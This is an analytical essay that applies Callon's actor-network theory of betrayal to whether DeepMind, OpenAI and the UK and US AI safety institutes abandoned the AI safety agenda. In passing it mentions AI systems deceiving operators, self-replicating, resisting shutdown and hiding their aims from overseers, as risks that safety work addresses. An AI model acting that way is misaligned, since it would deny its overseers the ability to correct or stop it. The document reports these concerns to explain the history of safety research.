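# Enrolled allies who defected from the AI safety agenda

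## What the AI safety agenda asked of its allies

The AI safety agenda is the programme to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence through research, restraint and oversight. Its supporters worry about misuse, such as a chatbot that helps someone make a chemical weapon, but their most distinctive fear is loss of control, meaning that people may build systems so capable and independent that nobody can correct them or switch them off. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists some abilities that could lead to this, among them deceiving human operators, self-replicating and adapting to human attempts to intervene.

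The people who first held this agenda had few means of acting on it, so they looked for allies. They helped found or fund companies that would build AI carefully, and they persuaded governments to set up institutes that would test it. Several of those companies now build the most powerful models in existence, and in 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names. Whether these are betrayals depends on what the allies had committed to and on what "betrayal" means. Actor-network theory, a school of sociology, gives the word a specific meaning that implies no moral judgment, as part of a wider account of how people gain power by recruiting others.

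### A small field in need of help

According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the community around the agenda began to form in the early 2000s. It drew on effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good possible), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the study of threats to humanity's survival. It was separate from "AI ethics" researchers, who focus on harms AI already causes.

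The AI safety field was also tiny. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Seb Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on the risk from machine superintelligence. In 2014 almost all the work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which spent $1.75 million between them. Spending across the field rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. By then more than fifty organisations had some AI safety programme, but MIRI, still the largest research group, had only seven research fellows. These totals are rough, because Farquhar guessed at the figures for industry and left out computer scientists whose work might have helped but who didn't think of it as AI safety. *Building the field of AI safety* counts a few dozen people working full time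 on the problem in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025.

*Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that the backers of one new company, OpenAI, promised it $1 billion at its launch in December 2015. That is about three hundred times what the whole AI safety field spent that year, by Farquhar's count. Elon Musk backed OpenAI and also helped to pay for a safety research centre at Oxford through a charity, the Future of Life Institute.

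Safety researchers were short of laboratories as well as money. They can learn much of what they want to know about a powerful model only by working on one, and companies built the models. In 2018, OpenAI made the breakthrough that led to GPT. A university could in principle have made it, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, since training a language model then took only a handful of graphics chips. Farquhar noted that several key people had already left non-profits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016. That same year, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made AI safety one of its focus areas, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

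The agenda also needed legal authority. A state, unlike a charity, can oblige a company to open a model to inspection or keep it off the market. States also hold secret information, and the UK government argued that only governments could run tests that bear on national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge.

The most important allies in this story were three companies and two public bodies. Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010 to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full range of human mental abilities), and Legg has led its AGI safety team, according to TIME. OpenAI started on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, and its launch statement, OpenAI (2015), put the benefit of humanity ahead of financial return. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety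 as their declared purpose. The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (the UK institute) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American government announced its own AI Safety Institute (the US institute), also in November 2023. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

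### Three researchers, some fishermen and the scallops

Actor-network theory goes back to a 1981 essay by the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour. The theory explains power by how some actors, which need not be human, recruit others and hold them to roles. *Networks*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, describes the theory's idea that relations form and change the actors within them, so actors do not enter an alliance with fixed natures.

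Much of the theory's vocabulary for recruiting allies comes from *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986), which followed three marine biologists who wanted to rebuild the scallop stock in St Brieuc Bay, Brittany. At nearby Brest, the stock had all but vanished in the 1970s after starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging. The St Brieuc stock was also shrinking, but more slowly, because the boats stayed in port for half the year. Buyers prefer scallops with their coral (the bright roe), which the local ones lose in spring and summer.

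The three researchers had seen a remedy in Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea, let the larvae attach and grow out of reach of predators, then sowed the young shellfish on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later. Nobody knew whether the French species would attach. Fishermen had seen only adults in their dredges, and scientists had hardly studied the animal.

The researchers built an alliance around that one question. They argued that the fishermen needed the answer to protect their long-term income, scientific colleagues needed it to advance knowledge, and the scallops needed it to survive. All three groups now depended on the researchers' experiment, which Callon calls an obligatory passage point.

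He calls the whole process *translation*, which means restating what others want so that getting it seems to depend on one's own project. The fishermen of St Brieuc wanted good catches. The researchers' reports restated this as a wish to restock the bay, and therefore a need for research on larvae. The reports described an average fisherman and left open whether the men of the bay had a common will.

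A plan alone does not keep allies in their roles. Callon uses *interessement*, which he traces to the Latin for being in between, to describe the devices that keep them there by weakening their ties to rival projects. His model is the towline, a line of fine-netted bags that the researchers sank in the bay. Larvae could cling to the inside of the bags, where the netting stood between them and the starfish, currents and dredges. The researchers used meetings with the fishermen's professional organisations, graphs of the falling stock and accounts of the Japanese success to keep the fishermen in their role.

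*Enrolment* is the point at which an ally accepts the role offered to it. For the scallops, acceptance meant attaching themselves to the collectors, and the researchers had trouble getting them to do so. Only four of six towlines worked properly, disturbances shook larvae loose, straw and broom in the collectors slowed their growth, and the numbers never reached Japanese levels. Scientific colleagues also bargained, and found the results convincing once the researchers agreed to credit earlier work that had predicted them. The fishermen's representatives watched with amusement and agreed in advance to accept whatever the specialists concluded. Their consent was the easiest to obtain and had not yet been tested.

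Those representatives were *spokespersons*, people who speak for a group that may later disown them. Callon applies the idea to the larvae too. About a hundred larvae in the nets stood for all the scallops on the seabed, much as a few delegates stood for all the fishermen, and he compares counting larvae to counting ballots. He writes, "To speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak." In November 1974, in a lecture theatre at Brest, the three researchers spoke for scallops, fishermen and science together. Every ally was in place at that point, but the alliance did not last.

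Callon describes shellfish and scientists in the same terms so that neither nature nor society is assumed to explain the other. Applied to AI, this approach can count a company charter, a block of shares or a supply of computer chips as part of what holds an ally in place, just as a net does. The comparison is limited because companies and governments, unlike larvae, can read the terms of their alliances and propose new ones.

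### The role offered to companies

In AI, the agenda's early proponents play the part of the three researchers, and nobody set out the companies' role in a contract. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published one detailed statement of that role, *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes in February 2023, after all three companies had started. He disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI and held equity in both.

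He wanted careful companies to exist because he expected careless ones to exist anyway. If the careful developers together had the more powerful systems, they could take their time making them safe. So he asked companies to staff their safety teams well and give them real influence, to work with outside researchers, and to guard their models against theft more strictly than ordinary business required. Otherwise, a careless rival could steal a careful company's model and rush it into use. He asked them to avoid hype by putting out fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers. He also asked them to decide beforehand when they would stop training more powerful models, and whom they would tell if they believed they had built a dangerous one.

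Holding back costs money, and Karnofsky expected owners and staff to object. Shareholders of a standard corporation might even sue it for keeping a profitable but dangerous system off the market. He therefore favoured legal forms that give directors more freedom, such as a public benefit corporation or a business controlled by a non-profit, and he advised companies to choose investors and employees who would accept such sacrifices. These are devices of interessement in Callon's sense, meant to weaken shareholders' influence over the company.

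Yet the company also had to raise funds, hire well and stay able to build cutting-edge systems, or its caution would make no difference. Karnofsky likened this to walking a tightrope. He thought the world would be better off if powerful AI came later, but gave some weight to the case for speeding up when it helps a particular company succeed.

The role is hard to police because a company that trains a stronger model than its rivals may be doing its part or deserting it, and Karnofsky's account gives no way to tell which. He hoped companies would help draw such lines by naming the abilities that would make a system dangerous and the precautions that would follow. But he also thought their commitments should generally not be binding, because nobody could foresee events well enough to write binding ones. He suggested that when a company presents a decision as a service to humanity, outsiders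 ask whether a company that only wanted commercial success would have decided the same. In the Cold Takes essay, he also replied to cynics that if caution brings a company good publicity and good recruits, then enough people care about the risk to make caution good for business, which he counted as progress.

The companies willingly accepted the agenda's general aims. In an early statement of its *Mission*, for instance, OpenAI pledged to build safe AGI and spread its benefits widely.

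### The role offered to governments

Supporters of the agenda agreed less about what to ask of governments. In a companion essay on Cold Takes, *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky wrote that most forms of early government involvement made him nervous. He argued that governments find it harder than companies to discard rules that no longer make sense. He also thought they favour the "competition frame", in which the danger is that another country develops advanced AI first, over the "caution frame", in which the race itself endangers everyone. His requests were therefore modest. He wanted governments to recruit people who understood the gravest risks, pay for alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as their makers intend), track other countries' progress, and stay free to monitor and regulate AI later. He generally opposed AI companies trying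 to draw governments' attention to AI.

By November 2023 Britain and the United States had gone further and taken on the job of testing advanced models independently and using the results to inform policy. The UK government gave its AI Safety Institute the mission of preventing rapid advances in AI from taking Britain and humanity by surprise. Companies did most of the testing of the strongest systems themselves, and no outsider could verify their findings, so the institute would run its own evaluations, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, officials and scientists. It undertook to assess new models before and after release for misuse, harm to society, loss of control, and how easily someone could break their safeguards.

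The American institute had a similar role. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body for measurement and technical standards. The institute's staff were to evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for safety and security, and give researchers places to test for new risks. Their three broad goals, set in May 2024, were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the institutions working in the field.

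Neither institute got the legal authority that had made governments attractive as allies. The British institute was not a regulator. It would not certify systems as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them, and companies would share information with it voluntarily. In America, the leading companies' safety promises were also voluntary. The two states instead brought expertise, access to secrets and official standing to the alliance.

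The allies had their own reasons for joining. The UK government wanted growth and better public services from AI, and reasoned that more people would adopt AI systems if they were safer. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, made the same argument in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024): "Safety fosters innovation". This is translation, in which a wish for prosperity becomes a reason to test for loss of control. That reason depends on ministers believing that safety and adoption go together, so a minister who came to think that safety work slowed adoption would have much less reason to remain an ally.

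## What counts as betrayal in actor-network theory

The alliance that gathered at Brest in November 1974 broke up within a few years. The three researchers sank their collectors in St Brieuc Bay in later seasons, but the nets stayed empty. Callon lists the water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease among their explanations. Each let them keep believing that larvae of the local species do attach in principle, and that something in the bay had prevented it. He also raises the less comfortable possibility that the first season's larvae had attached by accident.

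The researchers had moved the young scallops from that first season, the only successful one, to a patch of seabed behind a protective belt of concrete. Within two years, on Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen broke with the researchers and dredged the scallops up. They gave no explanation. Demand for scallops jumps at Christmas, even though prices are very high then.

The researchers' scientific colleagues, their laboratory director and the bodies that had agreed to fund the experiment all grew sceptical. The three researchers had spoken for the whole bay, but now they had to defend their right to speak for any part of it.

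### Leaving, disowning and distorting

Callon calls this stage dissidence, or betrayal, and his story contains three different things that the word can mean.

An ally can leave its role. In Callon's study, the larvae's role was to settle in the bags, and the fishermen's was to leave the young scallops alone while the stock recovered. In the end neither group did so. Callon doesn't require an ally to declare or intend a betrayal, so the larvae's failure to settle counts as much as the fishermen's decision to take the scallops.

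A group can disown its spokesperson. The fishermen's delegates had backed the plan, but the men who had elected them did not abide by it. Callon likens this to union members who meet a deal made in their name with silent indignation. He applies the same idea to the shellfish, since later generations did not behave as the larvae that represented them at Brest had. Anyone who recruits an organisation by talking to a few people at the top runs this risk. A founder may sincerely accept a role on behalf of investors and staff who never agreed to it.

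Translators can also betray the people they speak for. Callon cites the Italian saying *traduttore, traditore* ("translator, traitor") and thinks it is a short step from one to the other. The researchers' reports described fishermen who would chase scallops down to the last one, but who favoured restocking because they knew their long-term interests. Callon notes that with scallops it is profitable to catch even the last one. The researchers built their alliance on far-sighted fishermen who may not have existed. If they didn't, the researchers' account was already false when the Christmas Eve catch exposed it. Callon leaves the question open, and thinks only the course of events could settle whether the fishermen were a group with shared long-term interests.

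The project survived the betrayals. The researchers altered their devices for catching larvae and began a large campaign to educate the fishermen and get them to choose other representatives. Callon reports that by 1984 the fishermen of the bay were earning about £25,000 a year after expenses, for five hours' work a week during half the year, and he credits this to the alliances of the preceding decade. So an ally that leaves can sometimes come back on new terms, and the same defection can look like a collapse or a temporary dispute, depending on when an observer stops watching.

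### When every translation is a betrayal

The sociologist John Law takes the Italian pun much further in *Traduction / Trahison* (2006), whose French title means "translation / betrayal". Law argues that anyone who represents a thing also betrays it, because the representation is never the thing itself. He applies this to actor-network theory too. Asked to summarize the theory, he retells several colleagues' case studies instead, arguing that a faithful summary would contradict a theory that doubts faithful translation.

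One of the studies, by Madeleine Akrich, follows a Swedish machine that pressed sawdust and bark into fuel briquettes. Nicaragua was short of fuel and wanted one. But most Nicaraguans lived far from the forests, which rebel forces held. Engineers tried rice waste instead, which failed, and then cotton stalks, which worked. Farm workers were too busy to gather the stalks. A machine from Sudan pulled them up but left them on the ground, so someone had to build another that also baled them. After two good years, the stored stalks began to crumble into powder because a pest that normally lives in bamboo had infested the new bales, which were looser. Industry turned out not to want the briquettes because its boilers could not burn them, but bakers kept buying them as the price rose.

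By the end, the raw material, the equipment and the customers had all changed. Law says the machine was the same in one sense and different in another. Its purpose was still to turn plant waste into fuel for people who lacked it. If the Swedes had insisted on sawdust and factories, they would have kept the machine faithful to their original plan but produced no briquettes.

Law's sense of betrayal is too broad to serve as a test by itself. If every translation is a betrayal, then every ally of the AI safety agenda betrayed it by joining, as did every ally of any other cause. Deciding whether a particular company or institute defected requires Callon's narrower sense, in which an ally refuses a role it had accepted or disowns the person who accepted it on its behalf. But Akrich's briquette case is a reason not to treat every change as a refusal. An ally may drop the methods and vocabulary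 its recruiters had in mind and still do what they needed from it.

Another of Law's examples shows that an ally can strengthen its role by contradicting it. Vicky Singleton studied British general practitioners in the national cervical screening programme. The doctors told women that the test was simple and painless, though they knew that it could hurt and that some women would have to repeat it. In public they relied on the laboratory's results, though they knew how much uncertain judgement went into them. They criticised the target of testing 80 per cent of the women at risk every five years as crude, but they wanted to meet it, partly because they earned extra for doing so. Singleton argues that this wavering kept the programme going, because doctors brought some women in by sounding certain and kept others from walking away by admitting their ignorance and leaving the choice to them.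 So when a company's chief executive warns of catastrophe one day and launches a product the next, the contradiction alone doesn't show that the company has defected. One has to find out whether anyone who relied on the company has lost what they relied on.

### How a rival gains an ally

Allies usually leave for something else. Callon draws interessement as a triangle of recruiter, ally and rival. The rival, which at St Brieuc was the starfish, remains after the nets go up. It can use the recruiter's own method to draw the ally to itself, which weakens the ally's tie to the recruiter.

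This is called counter-enrolment. The term appears in the title of a 1982 article by Callon and Law, *On Interests and Their Transformation: Enrolment and Counter-Enrolment*, which Callon cites for the view that interests are themselves open to question. On this view, people don't start with a fixed set of interests that an observer can infer from their class or profession, but acquire interests through the alliances they enter. Latour (1999) describes the resulting quarrel among sociologists of science. Some of them, especially a school based in Edinburgh, held that one can attribute interests to a social group from a general idea of how society is made up. Latour answers with the example of Louis Pasteur. Many groups outside the laboratory came to feel that Pasteur's experiments were vital to their own plans, and in Latour's view they felt this because Pasteur had worked to enlist them.

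The dispute changes how one explains a betrayal. If interests are fixed, an ally leaves because of what it always wanted, such as money for a company or growth for a ministry, and there is nothing more to explain. If alliances form interests, a rival may have changed what the ally wanted, and one can look for the rival and the means it used. The second approach requires more evidence and is harder to refute, because a determined analyst can find some rival behind almost any change.

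*Reason for Treason* (Fan, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a historical study of wartime defection, gives some idea of what such evidence looks like. It traces the careers of more than 2,800 colonels and generals in the Chinese Nationalist army during the war with Japan, and examines which of them joined the puppet regimes that the Japanese had set up. Officers were more likely to defect if they had risen slowly, if they had fallen behind their old schoolmates and men from their home towns, or if colleagues who had already defected had better prospects on the other side. In Callon's terms, poor promotion had weakened the tie between the officer and the army, and the success of earlier defectors strengthened the rival's offer. These are tendencies across a large group, so they cannot explain why any one general changed sides, and an army at war is very different from a software company.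 Still, the study shows that one can investigate both the weakening of the old tie and the pull of the new one without guessing at anybody's true loyalties.

### The people left out

Callon tells the story of St Brieuc by following the three researchers, so everyone else appears as somebody they managed or failed to recruit. Vasilis Galis and Francis Lee wrote *A Sociology of Treason* (2014) to correct this. They argue that treason accompanies every translation, because people who build an alliance also shut others out and break up the alliances those others are trying to build. Callon divides translation into four moments: defining the problem, interessement, enrolment, and mobilisation, in which allies line up behind a spokesperson. Galis and Lee give each moment an opposite. They say these pairs make it possible to describe powerlessness as something people do to others over time, whereas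 most accounts treat it as a condition some groups happen to be in.

Galis and Lee study the Athens Metro between 1991 and 1993. Organisations of disabled people tried to intervene in the first construction works to make the system accessible. They were building their own alliance of passengers, lifts, engineers and public money around that aim. According to Galis and Lee, the Greek government kept the organisations out of the design process and worked to break the link between accessibility and the metro.

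The metro did become accessible. Elliniko Metro's *Facilities for PSNs in Stations and Trains* (PSNs are persons with special needs) confirms that the original contract had no accessibility provisions, and credits the metro company and the ministry with recognising the need and adding them. Galis (2026) recalls in a lecture, *Research without dead time*, that an architect who worked on the system gave a similar account in an interview, saying that disabled people had contributed little and that engineers and architects had made the metro accessible. Galis is an avowed supporter of the disability movement and the architect had a professional reputation to protect, so neither is a disinterested witness. But if the organisations did help to win the lifts and ramps, they have also lost the credit, and a historian who relied on the official account would not know that they had been part of the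 alliance.

The Athens case guards against blaming the party now outside an alliance merely because the two sides no longer work together. A safety researcher who leaves a company after managers have stopped inviting safety staff to the meetings where they decide on new products has not deserted anyone. To distinguish desertion from exclusion, one has to know whether one party pushed the other out. Callon's story of empty nets and a Christmas raid is little help with this, because everyone who leaves in it does so without being pushed.

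### Describing without blaming

Callon describes shellfish and people in the same vocabulary, following a rule he calls generalised symmetry. The sociologist David Bloor had already asked scholars to explain both sides of a scientific dispute in the same kind of terms, whichever side turned out to be right. Callon extends this demand to nature and society. An analyst may choose any vocabulary but must use the same one for larvae and people. A companion rule, agnosticism, forbids the analyst to judge the parties' positions.

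The reason for avoiding words of blame has more to do with explanation than fairness. Sociologists of science had stopped saying that a theory won because it was true or efficient, since such words, in Callon's phrase, "denote the actor's success without explaining the reasons for it". Words of blame have the same defect. Calling the fishermen greedy does not explain why they held off from the raid until that Christmas or why the delegates could not restrain them. It also draws attention away from the researchers, who had taken the delegates' word for the consent of the whole port. The same rule protects the researchers, and Callon never calls their belief that the larvae attach themselves an illusion or a blunder.

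He does not always follow his own rule against blame. He calls the human traitors, the fishermen, a "horde" who take the scallops "shamelessly", but uses no comparable language for the starfish.

Some scholars in the same tradition reject the ban. Galis recalls being struck, as a student, by the sociologist Joan Fujimura's declaration that she wanted to take sides. He came to think that the neutral researcher is a myth, and that scholars should say openly whom they support. He objects to scholars who pretend to stand above a conflict between a ministry and people in wheelchairs, and so leave the ministry's advantages as they were. This is a fair criticism of symmetry as a complete ethic for scholars, but a weaker one of symmetry as a way of finding out what happened. Galis insists that scholars can take a side and still have valid data, and a supporter of the disability movement needs an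 accurate account of how the ministry kept the organisations out, perhaps more than a neutral observer does.

A different objection concerns the use of the word "defected" for AI companies and institutes, since most people hear it as an accusation of desertion. Mrovlje (2023), in *The ambiguity of betrayal*, a study of how South Africans remember resistance and its traitors, writes that betrayal is usually seen as a deliberate act that springs from moral weakness. If "defected" implies this, an analyst who claims to be neutral and blame nobody cannot justify using it.

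The reply is that one can establish what somebody did and judge it afterwards. *Reason for Treason* depends on this separation. A historian can determine from career records whether a general joined a puppet regime, and two historians who agree on that may still disagree about whether the general was a villain, a coward or a person with no good options. Mrovlje objects that societies which demonise traitors miss how ambiguous betrayal can be for people acting under pervasive oppression. That objection fits the reply, because one can see the ambiguity only after separating what somebody did from what it deserved.

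Separating fact from verdict works best when the two sides are easy to tell apart, and less well when no contract set out the ally's role, as with the AI companies. A critic could define the role so strictly that any commercial success would violate it, and a supporter of the companies could define it so loosely that nothing would. Either definition would build the verdict into the facts. The separation therefore holds only if the analyst takes the role from what the ally itself said, signed or did when it joined, and leaves the case undecided where those terms are vague.

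With that condition, "defected" means that an ally accepted a role and then acted against it, a claim that evidence can support or refute. An ally that defected may still have been right to do so, depending on whether it had made a promise, how free it was to act otherwise, who was harmed, and whether the role was worth keeping.

### Betrayal and its neighbours

Several other concepts describe allies that disappoint, and they are easy to confuse. An invented case helps distinguish them.

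Suppose a bird charity persuades a farmer to leave a meadow unmown until August so that corncrakes can raise their chicks in the long grass. The farmer signs a three-year contract, hangs the charity's sign on the gate and shows visitors round. In the fourth year, when the contract has expired but the sign is still up, a dairy offers a good price for early grass and the farmer mows in May. The farmer has broken no promise, but this is still a betrayal in Callon's sense, because the farmer had accepted the role of protector and dropped it for somebody else's project while still displaying the charity's sign. If the farmer had instead left the grass alone in the second year but forgotten to send in the nest count the contract required, that would have been a broken promise but not a betrayal, since the birds still had their meadow.

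*Defection in game theory* is narrower than betrayal in actor-network theory because it concerns only choices and payoffs, and wider because nobody needs to have recruited the players or given them a role. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, a player defects by choosing the move that gives them a better result whatever the other player does, although both would be better off if neither chose it. An AI company that speeds up because its rivals will speed up anyway may be defecting in this sense, but if it never had anything to do with the safety agenda, it would not be betraying that agenda.

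*Mission drift* is the gradual replacement of an organisation's founding purpose without any single decision to abandon it, a pattern known since the sociologist Robert Michels wrote about socialist parties. It concerns an organisation's relation to its own past, whereas betrayal concerns its relation to those who recruited it. If the farmer had mown a week earlier each year, the meadow would gradually have stopped serving as a nursery, and the charity would have lost its ally without any single May morning on which the loss occurred. A betrayal can therefore happen through drift, but drift can also happen to an organisation that nobody had enrolled in anything.

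*Co-optation*, a term associated with the sociologist Philip Selznick, means taking outsiders into an organisation to win their support, in exchange for some influence on its policy. The dairy might offer the charity's director a seat on its board. It would gain the director's support, and the director could raise the subject of corncrakes at every meeting. At this point nobody would have left a role. If the director then began to defend mowing in May, the director would have betrayed the charity, but the dairy would have betrayed no one. In the AI cases, co-optation draws attention to people who left the safety community to work for companies, and to the companies themselves.

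*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It requires both a regulator and an industry that gains. The British and American institutes had no power to regulate, and a public body can also leave its role because a minister or president wants something else from it, without any company's involvement. Capture is therefore one possible answer to who won an institute over, and it needs evidence of the industry's role.

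An *honest change of mind* is the hardest to separate from betrayal because both can involve the same conduct. Suppose the farmer reads new research, concludes that corncrakes do better in short grass, and mows in May for the birds' sake. That is exactly what the farmer did when the dairy was paying. Callon would count both as dissidence because he sets motives aside. He says it matters little whether genes or a divine plan make scallops behave as they do. But motives matter a good deal to anyone who wants to reach a verdict. We would normally expect someone who has honestly changed their mind to say so, give reasons that the old allies could check, and take the sign off the gate. These are only clues, because someone with a good offer from a dairy has every reason to find the new research convincing, and may not know whether the offer or the research persuaded them.

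### Four questions for each case

Callon's story and its later critics suggest four questions to put to each company and institute.

*What role was offered?* At St Brieuc, the fishermen's role was to leave the young scallops alone and wait for a larger stock. The answer must come from documents of the time and should record who wrote them, because a recruiter may have misdescribed an ally's wishes. Where their accounts differ, the ally's own words are the better guide to what it agreed to do.

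Allies can betray a project only if they first accepted their role in it, however much the recruiters had hoped they would. At St Brieuc, the only evidence of acceptance was the delegates' ready consent. Callon admits in a note that this did not mean all the fishermen supported the plan, only that they did not interrupt the talks. Because this evidence is weak, the raid looks less like a change of heart than like the fishermen's response to being asked, for the first time, to give something up. Evidence of acceptance is stronger when the ally gave something up to join, such as money, legal freedom or a business opportunity.

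The fishermen clearly departed from their role when they dredged the reserve, because this destroyed what the plan depended on. Changes of tone or name are weaker evidence, since they may signal a departure, hide one or accompany no change in the work. Singleton's doctors, for example, complained about their programme for years but kept it running.

An ally may leave its role because a rival project drew it away. In Callon's study, the fishermen were drawn away by the Christmas market and the larvae, according to the researchers, by currents and predators. An ally can also leave without being recruited by anyone, because it runs out of money or loses interest. When a rival does seem to be involved, an analyst should be able to name what it offered and show that the offer came before the departure. The order of events needs particular care because, as Callon remarks, such connections become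 visible and plausible only afterwards, when it is easy to find a motive for whatever the ally did.

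## DeepMind and OpenAI: founding promises and later conduct

Founders of both DeepMind and OpenAI said publicly that machines smarter than people might do enormous damage. OpenAI published commitments based on that concern, so its later conduct is fairly easy to check against them. DeepMind promised much less, and Google soon had the final say over those promises.

### DeepMind before and after Google

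Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), ends with a discussion of how powerful a superintelligent machine would be and why people should prepare for it. In 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Legg answered questions on LessWrong, a web forum where many early supporters of the safety agenda met. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. In January 2015, all three DeepMind founders signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for research to keep AI reliable and beneficial.

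Yet they had started DeepMind to build the technology that worried them. Its motto was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The founders cast themselves as careful builders, and the best evidence that they meant it is the research they funded. In 2016, for example, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published a method for designing learning agents that do not learn to prevent people from switching them off. The work addressed loss of control, and Armstrong's institute was one of the two that had made up almost the whole field in 2014.

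Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. The founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale, and TIME later reported that they also obtained a commitment to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance work. The sale gave DeepMind far more computing power than a university could offer, but it also gave Google, an advertising company, final control over DeepMind's priorities. In Callon's terms, Hassabis and Legg were credible spokesmen for their laboratory but had no mandate to accept a role on Google's behalf.

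For nine years this mattered little, because DeepMind worked apart from Google Brain, the parent company's other large AI group. In January 2023 Hassabis told TIME that he would advise against moving fast and breaking things. On 20 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged the two groups under Hassabis and said this would greatly accelerate Google's progress in AI. The new Google DeepMind released its first Gemini models that December, and Gemini is now among the world's most powerful model families. Hassabis and Legg kept warning about the danger, and in May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

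Google's clearest reversal came on 4 February 2025, when it deleted its list of AI uses that it would not pursue. It had published the list in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The list included weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a joint post that there was now a global contest for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. They kept a general commitment to human oversight, international law and human rights. Hassabis, one of the founders who had asked for limits on military use when Google bought DeepMind, was now endorsing the competitive framing that had worried Karnofsky.

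Some DeepMind staff had expected this. About two hundred of them signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its contracts with armed forces, TIME reported that August. They had relied on the pledge, so its removal was a loss to them. But the pledge covered weapons and surveillance, not loss of control. On the day it dropped the pledge, Google also published a stricter version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra precautions. The revision was the first to deal at length with models that might hide their aims from their overseers.

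### What OpenAI committed itself to

According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI's founders meant their laboratory to be everything that DeepMind and Google were not. In its December 2015 announcement, OpenAI warned that human-level AI could damage society if built or used incorrectly. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

That announcement has changed slightly since. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted it for the Future of Life Institute on the day it appeared. In this copy, OpenAI hoped to see AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website the sentence now ends at "as possible", without the word "safely", which had marked a limit on openness. The date of the edit is unknown.

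OpenAI described its role much more fully in its Charter of April 2018. It committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to persuading others in the field to adopt that research. It feared that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with a careful rival that got close to AGI first. It also expected to publish less of its research for reasons of safety and security. This reversed part of the 2015 announcement, but OpenAI announced the change in advance and gave a reason that outsiders could dispute.

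OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Critics of its later success tend to overlook this. The same month, its policy specialist Jack Clark (2018) told a committee of Congress that much of the company's research aimed to extend what AI can do, and cited a system that beat human champions at the video game Dota 2. Anyone in the safety community who helped OpenAI after April 2018 knew that it meant to lead the field, so its lead cannot count as a betrayal of them.

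In March 2019, when OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, it said that it was focusing on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI. Fifteen months later it began to sell access to its language model GPT-3. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had said only that this was its focus "today". Still, a supporter who joined in 2019 expecting a research laboratory would have found a software business by the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

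### The promise of computing power

OpenAI made its most specific commitment to the safety agenda on 5 July 2023. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control it. They proposed to build an automated researcher roughly as able as a human one, then run enormous numbers of copies of it to work on the problem. They would develop a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, search it automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and check their tests by deliberately training some misaligned models. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI dedicated 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

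OpenAI clearly accepted the role of ally when it said it shared the safety agenda's central fear and promised to give up a fifth of its computing power. As Lawfare pointed out, computing power is OpenAI's main expense, so the offer was substantial.

The terms were loose, however. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then owe the effort 20 units over four years. If it bought another 900 units in that time, those 20 units would be 2 per cent of its total. OpenAI also never said how it would spread the computing power over the four years. It pledged the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, which it expected many teams to work on, rather than to the Superalignment team alone.

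Ten months later the team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to 20 per cent. It got a much smaller share in the ordinary budget, which managers reset each quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between budgets, but the sources said senior staff routinely turned the team down. One source said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

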